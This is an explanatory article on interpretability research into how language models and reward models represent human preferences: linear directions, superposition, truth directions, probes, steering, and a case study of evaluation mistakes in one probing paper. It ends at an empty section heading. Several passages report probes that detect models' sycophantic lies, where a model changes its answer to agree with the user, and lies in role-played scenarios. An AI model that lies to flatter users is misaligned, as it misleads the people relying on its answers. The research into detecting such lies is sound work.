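# Is human preference one direction or many features in a language model's activations?

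## Background: activations, features and how preferences become a score

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Once a model can imitate text in general, developers usually train it further on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they like better, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each response a single score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score well. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such networks, ask how the networks represent the judgment that one response is better than another. It might be a single quantity, or it might be several separate judgments about accuracy, length, tone and safety that the network combines only when it computes the score.

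Suppose someone asks how many moons Mars has. One response is "Two: Phobos and Deimos." The other compliments the question, gives the same answer, explains that the names come from Greek words for fear and dread, and wrongly adds that Phobos is the smaller moon. An annotator comparing the two picks the long one. The annotator may have liked the warmth or the etymology, taken the length as a sign of effort, or noticed the mistake and thought it too small to matter. The dataset records only that the long response was chosen and the short one rejected. Thousands of such pairs can partly separate these motives if the qualities vary independently. But if friendly responses are nearly always long, we can't tell from the choices alone whether people wanted friendliness or length.

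### Activations and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains the geometric picture that most interpretability work relies on, in which the list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension for each number. This space may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

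The usual account of how an activation changes on its way up the stack comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer adds its output to the list it receives and passes the sum on. This running sum is the residual stream:

activation after layer L = starting vector of the token + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer L

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the residual streams of earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what has accumulated at the current token. Whatever a layer adds stays in the residual stream unless a later layer subtracts it. Because of attention, the activation at the last token of a response can carry information about the whole response, and reward models depend on this.

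The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out that although layers add their outputs to the residual stream, each output depends nonlinearly on everything added before it. If a researcher adds a vector v to the stream at layer 10, layers 11 to 20 compute different outputs, so the activation at layer 20 does not simply shift by v. Experiments show that adding vectors often changes behaviour in the intended way, but the architecture does not guarantee this.

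A direction is a vector in activation space, and projecting an activation onto it gives a number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. For an activation h and a direction u of length one, the projection is the dot product u·h, which multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the results. With h = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), it is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. If the direction vector has a different length, the dot product scales with that length, but the ranking of activations stays the same, and people often call this number a projection too. Researchers look at directions because the individual entries of the residual stream have no special role. Elhage and colleagues noted that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

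### Features as directions

That directions can carry meaning was known before transformers existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that vectors for words support a kind of arithmetic, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, popularised the general claim, now known as the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents and uses as a unit, such as "hedged" or "contains code". If several features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and their directions are W₁, W₂ and so on, the activation is

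x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

The hypothesis requires only that the model store a feature linearly in the activation. Working out whether a passage is hedged, for example, may still take a lot of nonlinear computation. One reason to expect features to be stored as directions is that a layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in a single step.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They found that a substantial share of the literature assumes the hypothesis in order to justify a method. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and others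 represent the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, although directions approximate some human-interpretable features well. These counterexamples don't refute the weak version, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could, since a defender can always reply that a feature that isn't linear was not one of the "some".

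Their remedy is to limit the claim to a named model, layer, feature and dataset. To be testable, the claim must also specify whether a linear function can read the feature off the activations or whether the model also uses the feature to produce its output. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier or regression trained on a frozen model's activations, can show that the feature is readable. Showing that the model uses it requires an intervention that changes the activation and has the predicted effect on the output.

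Whether a linear probe finds a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes that tried to tell black stones from white ones were right 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers instead trained the probes to distinguish the stones of the player about to move from the opponent's. The model represented the board linearly, but by player to move and opponent rather than by color. Similarly, "chosen by annotators" could be people's description of something the model represents in other terms.

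#### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model of human text presumably needs far more features than that. Superposition is the proposal that networks store the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. A large space has room for many such features because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, the others appear faintly active too.

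Elhage and colleagues (2022) showed that a small network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained it to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, where each feature was usually absent, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap is useful when features seldom occur together, because they then seldom interfere. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones.

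Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, have since worked out how many dimensions superposition requires. Let m be the number of features and k the largest number active at once. If features only have to be *stored* linearly and can be read by any method, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If each feature must also be *readable* by a linear probe to within a fixed error, about k² log m dimensions are enough, and the minimum is not much lower. Because the total number of features enters only through a logarithm, a layer can hold exponentially many. The number active at once has a much larger effect, since doubling it roughly quadruples the dimensions that linear reading requires. A judgment on a whole response involves many features at once, since the response may be long, warm, hedged and partly wrong, so reading those features linearly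 requires many more dimensions.

Garg and colleagues also distinguish the vector along which a model writes a feature from the vector that reads it best. Suppose a model with two dimensions writes length along (1, 0) and warmth along (0.6, 0.8). A short, warm response then has the activation (0.6, 0.8), and projecting it onto the length direction gives 0.6, even though the response is short. The vector (1, −0.75) reads length better because it is perpendicular to the warmth direction, so it gives 1 for pure length and 0 for pure warmth. Garg and colleagues show that a probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions to read its own feature cleanly, although those writing directions may overlap heavily with one another. A probe that predicts a quality well can therefore point in a different direction from the one along which the model writes that quality.

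Critics challenged superposition in late 2026, mainly as an account of single neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that it was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Probes and reward models typically read the residual stream, so overlapping directions are still a concern for them however the question about neurons is settled.

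Directions can also overlap because their meanings are related. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 directions in Llama models with 3 and 70 billion parameters. For each direction, they took ten pairs of opposites such as good and bad, subtracted the activation for one word in each pair from the activation for the other, and averaged the differences. Projections of 360 words onto these directions correlated with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans, from just above 0.3 on the weakest scale to over 0.8 on the strongest. If the 32 directions were perpendicular, any three dimensions would capture about 9% of their variance. The best three captured over 45% in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger. The leading dimension corresponded closely to positive versus negative evaluation in both the activations and the survey.

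When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed a word's activation along one direction, the model's ratings of that word on other scales also moved, in proportion to how closely the directions aligned. For example, pushing a word towards "beautiful" also tended to make the model rate it as softer. These are associations of single words, which are very different from judgments of whole responses, but they make it plausible that a model has a broad good–bad direction and that the directions for particular virtues partly align with it.

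### From comparisons to a score

No rule determines whether a reply is helpful, the way the rules of chess determine who has won. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this problem in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying to increase a reward. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the effect of the action is known exactly because the token is added to the text. Only the reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for helpfulness, so developers infer a reward from people's choices.

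The standard tool for that inference is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become more probable, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If the long answer about Mars starts out one point behind, the model gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of only 27%, and training raises the long answer's score relative to the short one's.

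This formula depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a score means little except in comparison with other responses' scores on the same prompt.

To build a reward model, developers usually start from a trained language model. Its output layer turns the last activation into one number for every token in the vocabulary, from which the model derives its probabilities for the next token. Developers remove that layer and put in a linear head, which produces a single number. The network runs over the prompt and the response, and the head takes the activation h at the final token and computes

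r = w·h + b.

The vector w has one entry per dimension of the activation, and b is a constant. Up to the length of w and the constant, the score is the projection of the last activation onto w, the reward direction. For a preference pair the constant cancels:

r(A) − r(B) = w·(h_A − h_B).

The predicted choice depends on how far the difference vector, the activation for one response minus the activation for the other, points along w. Training normally adjusts w and the layers below the head together, so the network learns activations from which the head can compute a useful score. Every reward model of this design computes its score along one direction, so the existence of that direction doesn't show how many features contribute to the score.

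It also matters that a reward model's head uses activations from the final layer. Mathematical arguments for linear representation mostly concern that layer, but Lee and colleagues report that experiments consistently find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, and that there is no settled explanation for this. A probe on a language model's middle layers and the head of a reward model may therefore pick up different information.

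In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes responses, the trained reward model scores them in place of the annotators, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, using the same Bradley–Terry formula but no separate reward model. When a reward model is used, its scoring errors affect what the language model learns. If friendliness and length add one point to the Mars answer's score and the error about Phobos subtracts only a fifth of a point, training will favour long, friendly answers with small errors.

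### Three things called preference

The word "preference" can refer to what annotators chose, what a reward model scores highly, or what a language model picks when offered alternatives. These can differ for the same pair of answers. The annotator chose the long answer about Mars, but a reward model trained on many annotators' choices might score the short one higher if most of the other annotators penalized errors. A language model asked which answer it would rather have written could pick either, for reasons unrelated to any reward model's training data.

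The question of one direction or many features is mainly about the annotators' choices and the reward model's scores. A language model's own choices are included for comparison. They can show whether a network that makes choices has something like a general internal scale of value, but the things that scale ranks highly may not be what people want.

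## What the two answers claim and how to tell them apart

Since a linear head always yields one reward direction, finding that direction can't settle whether a reward model has a single feature for quality. Suppose a model writes correctness, length and warmth along the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the head weighs them by a₁, a₂ and a₃. Its weight vector is

w = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃,

which is again one vector. A linear probe has the same limitation. Anyone who trains one to predict which response people chose gets a single direction back, whatever the activations contain.

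A two-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose a model represents correctness along f₁ = (1, 0) and length along f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the reward direction is w = (0.8, 0.4), which is half of f₁ plus half of f₂. A response with two units of correctness and no extra length has the activation (2, 0) and scores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A padded response with two units of length and no correctness has the activation (1.2, 1.6) and scores 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1.6 = 1.6, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Projecting onto f₁ to measure correctness helps only partly, because it gives 2 for the correct response and 1.2 for the padded one, which has no correctness.

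"The weight on length" is also ambiguous. Length enters w with a weight of 0.5, but one more unit of length raises the score by w·f₂ = 0.8, because the length direction overlaps with the correctness part of w. If the developers dropped the length term and used w = f₁, each unit of length would still raise the score by 0.6.

### Four hypotheses

Someone who asks whether preference is one direction or many features could have any of four claims in mind.

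One answer is that the model combines correctness, length, warmth and other features into a single quantity, overall quality, which its later layers use. These features then matter only as inputs to that quantity. If this is right, a probe trained on comparisons of medical answers should also work on poems, and changing the quantity should shift every judgment that depends on quality.

Alternatively, the features may stay separate, and the judgment may be their sum with fixed weights. A researcher can then read each quality separately and, in principle, change it separately. Whether a probe transfers to new topics depends on its training data. If the medical answers differ only in correctness and the poems only in warmth, a probe trained on the medical answers learns nothing about warmth and fails on the poems. A probe trained on both can recover weights that work for both.

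The weights might also change with the prompt or the person. Suppose an extra unit of length adds half a point when people ask for an essay and subtracts half a point when they ask a yes-or-no question. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the best linear probe gives length a weight of zero, although length matters in every pair. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so if their activations encode the prompt type in the same way, it cancels out of the difference vector and can't help a linear probe. To account for prompt type, the readout would have to multiply it by length.

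A reward model can do that multiplication in its lower layers and write the result, something like "suitable length for this prompt", along a direction that the head reads. The reward direction at the last layer can therefore stay fixed even if the weights change from prompt to prompt. It can't capture weights that change from person to person unless the input identifies the person, because the model gives each response only one score.

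The last possibility is that no linear readout captures the judgment, even for one kind of prompt and one person. People may like a moderate amount of hedging and dislike both none and a lot. If a layer represents only the amount of hedging, along one direction, no projection will rank the moderate response highest. This is a claim about a particular layer, since a later layer could compute the distance from the ideal amount and write that linearly. It can't be true of a standard reward model's own score at the final layer, where the score is a projection by construction. (Circular preferences, in which people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, are a separate difficulty, because no single score can reproduce them.)

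### Three senses of entanglement

Researchers often call the features behind a preference "entangled". The word can mean that directions overlap, that qualities occur together in the data, or that the effect of one quality depends on another.

Better measurement can correct for overlap between directions. In the example, the vector (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the length direction, gives 2 for the correct response and 0 for the padded one. Overlap also affects interventions. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed words along one scale, the side effects were much smaller in their 70-billion-parameter model than in the 3-billion one, but so were the intended effects. They concluded that the larger model resists steering in general, rather than that its features are more independent.

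A better readout is not enough to separate qualities that occur together in the data. Suppose correctness has the direction (1, 0) and length has the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the correct responses in a dataset average one more unit of correctness than the incorrect ones and half a unit more length, the difference between the two averages is (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4), which is tilted from the correctness direction towards the length direction. If the two qualities always rise together, only new data can separate them, such as pairs in which someone has lengthened a response without making it more correct.

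When the effect of one quality on preference depends on another quality, no measurement can remove that dependence, because it is part of what people prefer. For example, a confident tone may make an accurate answer better and a wrong one worse. Good data can show this pattern, but any single weight for confidence is an average over the accurate and wrong answers in the dataset, so it will change if their proportions change.

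### The precedent of truth

Interpretability researchers have similarly disputed whether language models have a "truth direction". Truth should be the easier case, since simple factual statements have clear labels that don't depend on anyone's taste.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models statements about which country a city is in, what Spanish words mean and which of two numbers is larger, and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. In the models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly labelled over 95% of the statements about Spanish words as true or false. The probes could hardly have done this unless the models represent something that true statements on both topics share.

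At one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, however, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the one that did so for the same statements with "not" inserted. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a second feature, such as "close association", could be responsible. Close association correlates with truth in plain statements, such as "Beijing is in China", and with falsehood in negated ones, such as "Beijing is not in China".

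Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this idea into a model with two directions:

activation ≈ average for the topic + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G points from false to true in both cases, while t_P reverses under negation. Going from false to true therefore moves the activation along t_G + t_P for affirmative statements and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. If a probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, its ability to separate negated statements depends on

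(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

When the two vectors are equally long, the probe can't separate negated statements at all. When t_P is longer, it labels them backwards.

In Llama 3 8B, two dimensions accounted for over 60% of the variance related to truth, and adding statements joined by "and" or "or" didn't produce a significant third dimension. A classifier built around t_G was right 94% of the time on topics it hadn't seen. It also correctly classified 95% of the model's lies and honest replies in role-played scenarios, compared with 79% for an ordinary probe.

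Bürger and colleagues analyzed only layer 12. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. Near that layer, probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost all negated ones, as the formula implies. At layer 12, the two directions explained about a third each. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P, and probes trained on affirmative statements worked on both kinds. The two-dimensional picture thus seems to describe one stage in the model's computation. Poulis and colleagues also found that truth became detectable at later layers for arithmetic and counting than for simple facts, and that instructing the model to assess correctness changed the truth direction. Not every model has a consistent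 truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

Other critics argued that truth directions are specific to a kind of task. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven datasets to train probes that predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. Probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions, but mostly failed to transfer between those and datasets on biology or mathematics. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A probe trained on six datasets did not do well on the seventh, and neither did the best weighted sum of the six separate probes.

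Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found something similar with a simpler method. They took the activation for the correct answer to a question, subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers, and averaged the differences over fifty questions. Across five models, no two of the directions for science questions, school biology and a test of truthfulness had a cosine similarity above about 0.31. In the three smaller models, choosing answers with the science direction improved accuracy in biology by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with using the models' own probabilities. It reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points on a task that involved picking the most natural ending for a passage.

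They also computed a direction from no answer to the correct answer. This direction was much more consistent from question to question, but in Gemma 2 2B it picked the right answer only 28% of the time, compared with 67% for the direction computed against wrong answers. It mostly captured the presence of an answer. A "preference direction" computed from good responses alone could fail in the same way, which is a reason to subtract the rejected response.

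Two probes with low cosine similarity can still measure the same thing, because activations vary along only some of the available dimensions. If the third coordinate never changes in the data, probes along (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) rank every example identically, even though their cosine similarity is −0.92. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimated in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) that their data varied along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions in Llama 3.3 70B. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gives more weight to dimensions along which the data vary explained 98%.

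Ying and colleagues also proposed that general and domain-specific directions coexist, which would reconcile the conflicting results. Their probes trained on single domains transferred well among statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. On sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, the same probes had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of about 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. But one probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so there was a general direction that the single-domain probes had missed. After removing several general directions, they still found others that worked in only one domain.

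A direction that works on every task may be a sum of specialised ones. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, and that both performed nearly as well as the specialised probes. This can happen when each task varies mainly along its own direction, so that the other terms in the sum hardly affect the ranking. Ying and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own general direction. A probe that predicts preferences on every topic is therefore no better evidence for a single quality feature than for a fixed sum of specialised ones.

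Training a model to be an assistant can change the answer too. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 8B, but only 0.59 in the chat version. If post-training can reorganise how a model represents truth, a preference direction found in a base model may not survive in the assistant built from it.

### Features with more than one dimension

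The two truth dimensions raise the question of when several dimensions belong to one feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal criterion. A multi-dimensional feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. A feature that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

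Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which is close to irreducible in this sense. Knowing one coordinate of a point on a circle leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are far from independent, however the circle is rotated. Engels and colleagues intervened on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to do arithmetic with days and months. They still consider these features linear in one respect, because each circle lies in a flat, low-dimensional part of activation space.

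By this criterion, the two truth dimensions are two separate features, because their coordinates in the formula, τ and τ·p, are independent in a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, half of each negated. A model would have an irreducible preference feature if, for example, it arranged tones of voice around a circle. A linear probe would read only one coordinate of that circle, so it could give the same value to two quite different tones.

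Irreducible features also make it harder to count features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Engels and colleagues argue that such a network will tend to represent a circular feature with many similar directions, and they found circular features by grouping those directions. The number of directions can therefore be larger than the number of features. There may also be more than one feature behind a single reward direction.

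### What the tests can and cannot show

Researchers have five main ways to choose among the hypotheses. They can train a probe on some topics and test it on others, or check whether a small neural network predicts choices from the same activations better than a linear probe does. They can null a direction, which means removing the part of each activation that lies along it, and see what remains readable. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs, or patch it by replacing an activation with one recorded on a different input. The hypotheses lead to different expectations:

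| Hypothesis | Transfer to new topics | Nonlinear readout | Nulling one direction | Steering or patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quality feature | A probe from one topic works on others | No gain | Nulling quality disables the judgment | All judgments of quality shift together |
| Fixed sum of features | A probe may fail where other qualities vary, but one trained on all topics works | No gain | Nulling one quality leaves the others working | Each quality has its own effect |
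| Changing weights | Even a probe trained on all topics does badly on some | Gain on mixed data, little within one kind of prompt or one person | The damage depends on the prompt or person | The same vector raises the score on some prompts and lowers it on others |
| No linear readout | Linear probes do badly even on their own topic | Gain even within one kind of prompt | No single direction accounts for the judgment | Effects are weak or erratic |

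Transfer results are usually ambiguous. A probe that has only learned to detect length will transfer to any topic where people prefer long responses, so successful transfer can reflect something that correlates with preference on both topics. A probe may also fail to transfer because the responses it was trained on didn't vary in the qualities that matter on other topics.

A gain from a nonlinear readout shows that the activations contain relevant information that the linear probe misses. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, because the added network may perform a computation that the model never does. If the gain disappears when a separate linear probe is fitted to each kind of prompt, the more likely explanation is that the weights differ between kinds of prompt.

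Nulling can make one feature look like several. In the two-dimensional example, (1, −0.75) reads correctness perfectly. Nulling that vector leaves only the component along (0.6, 0.8), which still contains 0.6 for every unit of correctness, now mixed with length. A new probe would find a second "correctness direction" although the model has one correctness feature. Ying and colleagues extracted five perpendicular directions by repeated nulling, each of which predicted truth well in all their domains, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has five general truth features. There is a further problem for preference. Even if a model does compute one quality feature, its ingredients may remain in the activation, and a new probe could predict people's choices from those. (Nulling the length direction itself would have a different cost, since it would also remove some correctness.)

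Steering shows whether later layers respond to a direction. Marks and Tegmark measured this on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction that logistic regression had learned from statements about cities scored 0.13. The difference between the average activations for true and false statements scored 0.77, although the two directions were about equally accurate as probes. They attribute this to logistic regression tilting away from overlapping features, as (1, −0.75) does, which gives a vector that is good for detecting truth but is not the one along which the model represents it. A steering failure may therefore mean only that the researcher added the wrong kind of vector.

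Successful steering doesn't identify the feature either. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, without any factual statements, scored 0.70 in the same experiment, even though it predicted truth poorly on many datasets. Several directions can also have similar effects. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared vectors from seven styles of prompt. For a given behaviour, the vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

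Ying and colleagues used steering to compare general and specialised truth directions in Llama 8B. On average, the specialised directions widened the gap between the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers by 0.05, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. This fits the idea that the general direction helps detect truth but plays no part in producing answers. But the effects were small, and the test contained only factual questions, which may have favoured directions learned from facts.

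Patching is best at locating information. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and replaced one activation at a time with its counterpart from a run with Toronto. The replacements that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement and just before the model's answer. Swapping a whole activation changes every feature it contains, so this can't show how many features are involved. A researcher can swap only the component along one direction, but then overlap between features is a problem again. In the two-dimensional example, copying the f₁ component of the padded response into a response with neither quality raises that response's score by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The increase would look like an effect of correctness, even though the padded response wasn't correct.

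## Reading human preference from a model that was not trained to judge

If a language model already represents qualities such as correctness and warmth, its activations may allow a researcher to predict which response people prefer, even though nobody has trained it as a reward model. The usual tool is a linear probe trained on difference vectors. The researcher runs the frozen model over both responses in each preference pair and takes an activation h for each response. Logistic regression then finds the vector w for which

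P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w·(h_A − h_B))

best fits the choices in the training pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, and the main difference from a reward model is that the layers below w stay fixed. The regression has no intercept, the constant term that would favour one side even if the two activations were identical. Swapping the responses therefore exactly reverses the score. The last step is to count how often the probe picks the chosen response in pairs that it hasn't seen, where guessing would give 50%.

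### A faint signal in one small model

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) applied this method to Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two final replies to the same conversation. For each reply, Kirin took the activations after the fourth pass and averaged them over the last 384 tokens of the conversation, which gave 2,048 numbers. Kirin trained the probe on 32,000 pairs, and it picked the reply people had chosen in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs (95% confidence interval 60.5 to 62.6%).

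Simple rules did much worse than the probe. Picking the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, and picking the reply whose activation had the larger norm (its length as a vector) was right 52.9% of the time. A regression on differences in both length and norm also scored 52.9%. The probe must therefore pick up more than length and norm, although Kirin notes that the comparison doesn't measure how much the probe relies on length indirectly.

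Kirin also trained small neural networks on the same pairs, using only the 512 directions along which the activations varied most. A network that scored each reply separately reached 64.9%, and one that took in both replies together reached 65.6%. The first network beat the earlier linear probe by 3.3 points, but about one point of this came from the restricted input, since a linear probe on the same 512 directions reached 62.5%. Nonlinearity accounts for the other 2.3 points (1.5 to 3.1), which is nearly a fifth of that probe's 12.5-point margin over chance.

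As with any nonlinear readout, the gain doesn't show that the model itself uses the extra information, or why the linear probe misses it. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF mixes ordinary requests for help with attempts to elicit harmful content. Complying probably makes a reply more likely to be preferred in the first case and less likely in the second. The prompt mostly cancels out of the difference vector, so a linear probe can't adjust for this, but a network that scores each reply in its context can. A preference for a moderate amount of something, such as hedging, would also produce a gain. Separate linear probes for the two kinds of conversation would help distinguish these explanations, but Kirin trained one probe on the mixture.

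### A property of each reply, or only of the comparison

People might choose a reply because it is better by some standard that applies to each reply alone, or because of how the two replies relate. Kirin's example of the second possibility is rock-paper-scissors, where no hand has a value of its own. The first version of the paper concluded that Ouro encodes preference as a comparison, because a probe trained on difference vectors did far better than one trained to label single replies as chosen or rejected. A linear probe can't support that conclusion, because

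w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

For example, if w = (0.5, 1), h_A = (3, 1) and h_B = (1, 1.5), the difference vector is (2, −0.5) and its score is 0.5. Scoring the replies separately gives 2.5 and 2, which also differ by 0.5. Every linear probe on difference vectors therefore gives each reply its own score, whether or not people's preferences can be described by such scores.

In the third version, Kirin ranked pairs with the single-reply probe and got 60.8%, too close to 61.5% to count as a difference. The same probe was right only 54.9% of the time when it labeled replies one at a time. We would expect this drop if scores depend partly on the conversation, since the worse reply to an easy question may then score higher than the better reply to a hard one.

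Kirin tested the question with nonlinear networks. One took in both replies and computed ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], where g can be a complicated function of the two activations, so it could in principle represent even circular preferences. The other scored each reply separately. The first network's lead was 0.7 points, with an interval from 0.0 to 1.4. Kirin had decided in advance to count this as an advantage only if the whole interval lay above zero, and to rule out an advantage of more than one point only if the whole interval lay below one. The result met neither condition. Two secondary comparisons, one using all four passes and one using a further-trained version of Ouro, gave leads of −0.3 and 0.0 points, and both ruled out an advantage of more than one point.

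The question matters for reward models because they also score each response separately. If much of human preference appeared only when responses were compared, a standard reward model couldn't learn that part. Kirin found little sign of this, but it tested only one family of small networks, and the best settings were at the edge of the range it searched.

### How 61% looked like 95%

The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2% for a larger nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for the linear probe. Both numbers came from testing mistakes that would be easy to repeat.

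The evaluator took two replies in order and gave a positive score if it rated the first one higher. The order was random during training, but in the test Kirin always put the chosen reply first. The evaluator had learned to add an average of 1.26 points to whichever reply came first. A pair whose content counted half a point against the chosen reply would therefore still score −0.5 + 1.26 = 0.76, which the test counted as a success. When Kirin reran the test, accuracy was 94.9% with the chosen reply first and 19.2% with it second.

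Scoring every pair in both orders and subtracting cancels the bonus. With this control, accuracy fell to 64.7%. Kirin had checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, and had found a strong negative correlation (−0.94) between the two sets of scores. That check could not detect a constant bonus, because adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. The bonus also distorted how accuracy appeared to change during training. With the chosen reply always first, accuracy rose from 83% to 95% after the second pass through the training data and fell to about 62% by the fifth, which Kirin had attributed to the learning-rate schedule. Scored in both orders, accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 65.3% and never fell sharply.

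The linear probe's 84.5% came from overlap between the training and test data. Kirin had turned each pair into two rows, the difference vector and its negative, and then split the rows at random between training and test sets, so many test rows were negatives of training rows. A probe without an intercept that classifies a row correctly also classifies its negative correctly. The test therefore partly measured how well the probe had memorised its training pairs.

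The same mistake made the single-reply probe look far worse than chance, at 21.75%. For 74% of the test replies, the training data contained the other reply from the pair, with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply that other reply's label, which was always wrong. The fix for both probes is to split the data by pair and check that no pair has rows in both the training and test sets.

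The second version fixed these errors, but its probes cut off the end of long conversations, the only place where the two replies differ. This made 615 of the 8,000 test pairs identical. Another 34 pairs already had identical texts, and the test counted all 649 as errors. The linear probe scored 56.5% on the combined activations from all four passes. Keeping the end of each conversation and giving ties half credit raised its score to 60.6%.

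### Other models and larger ones

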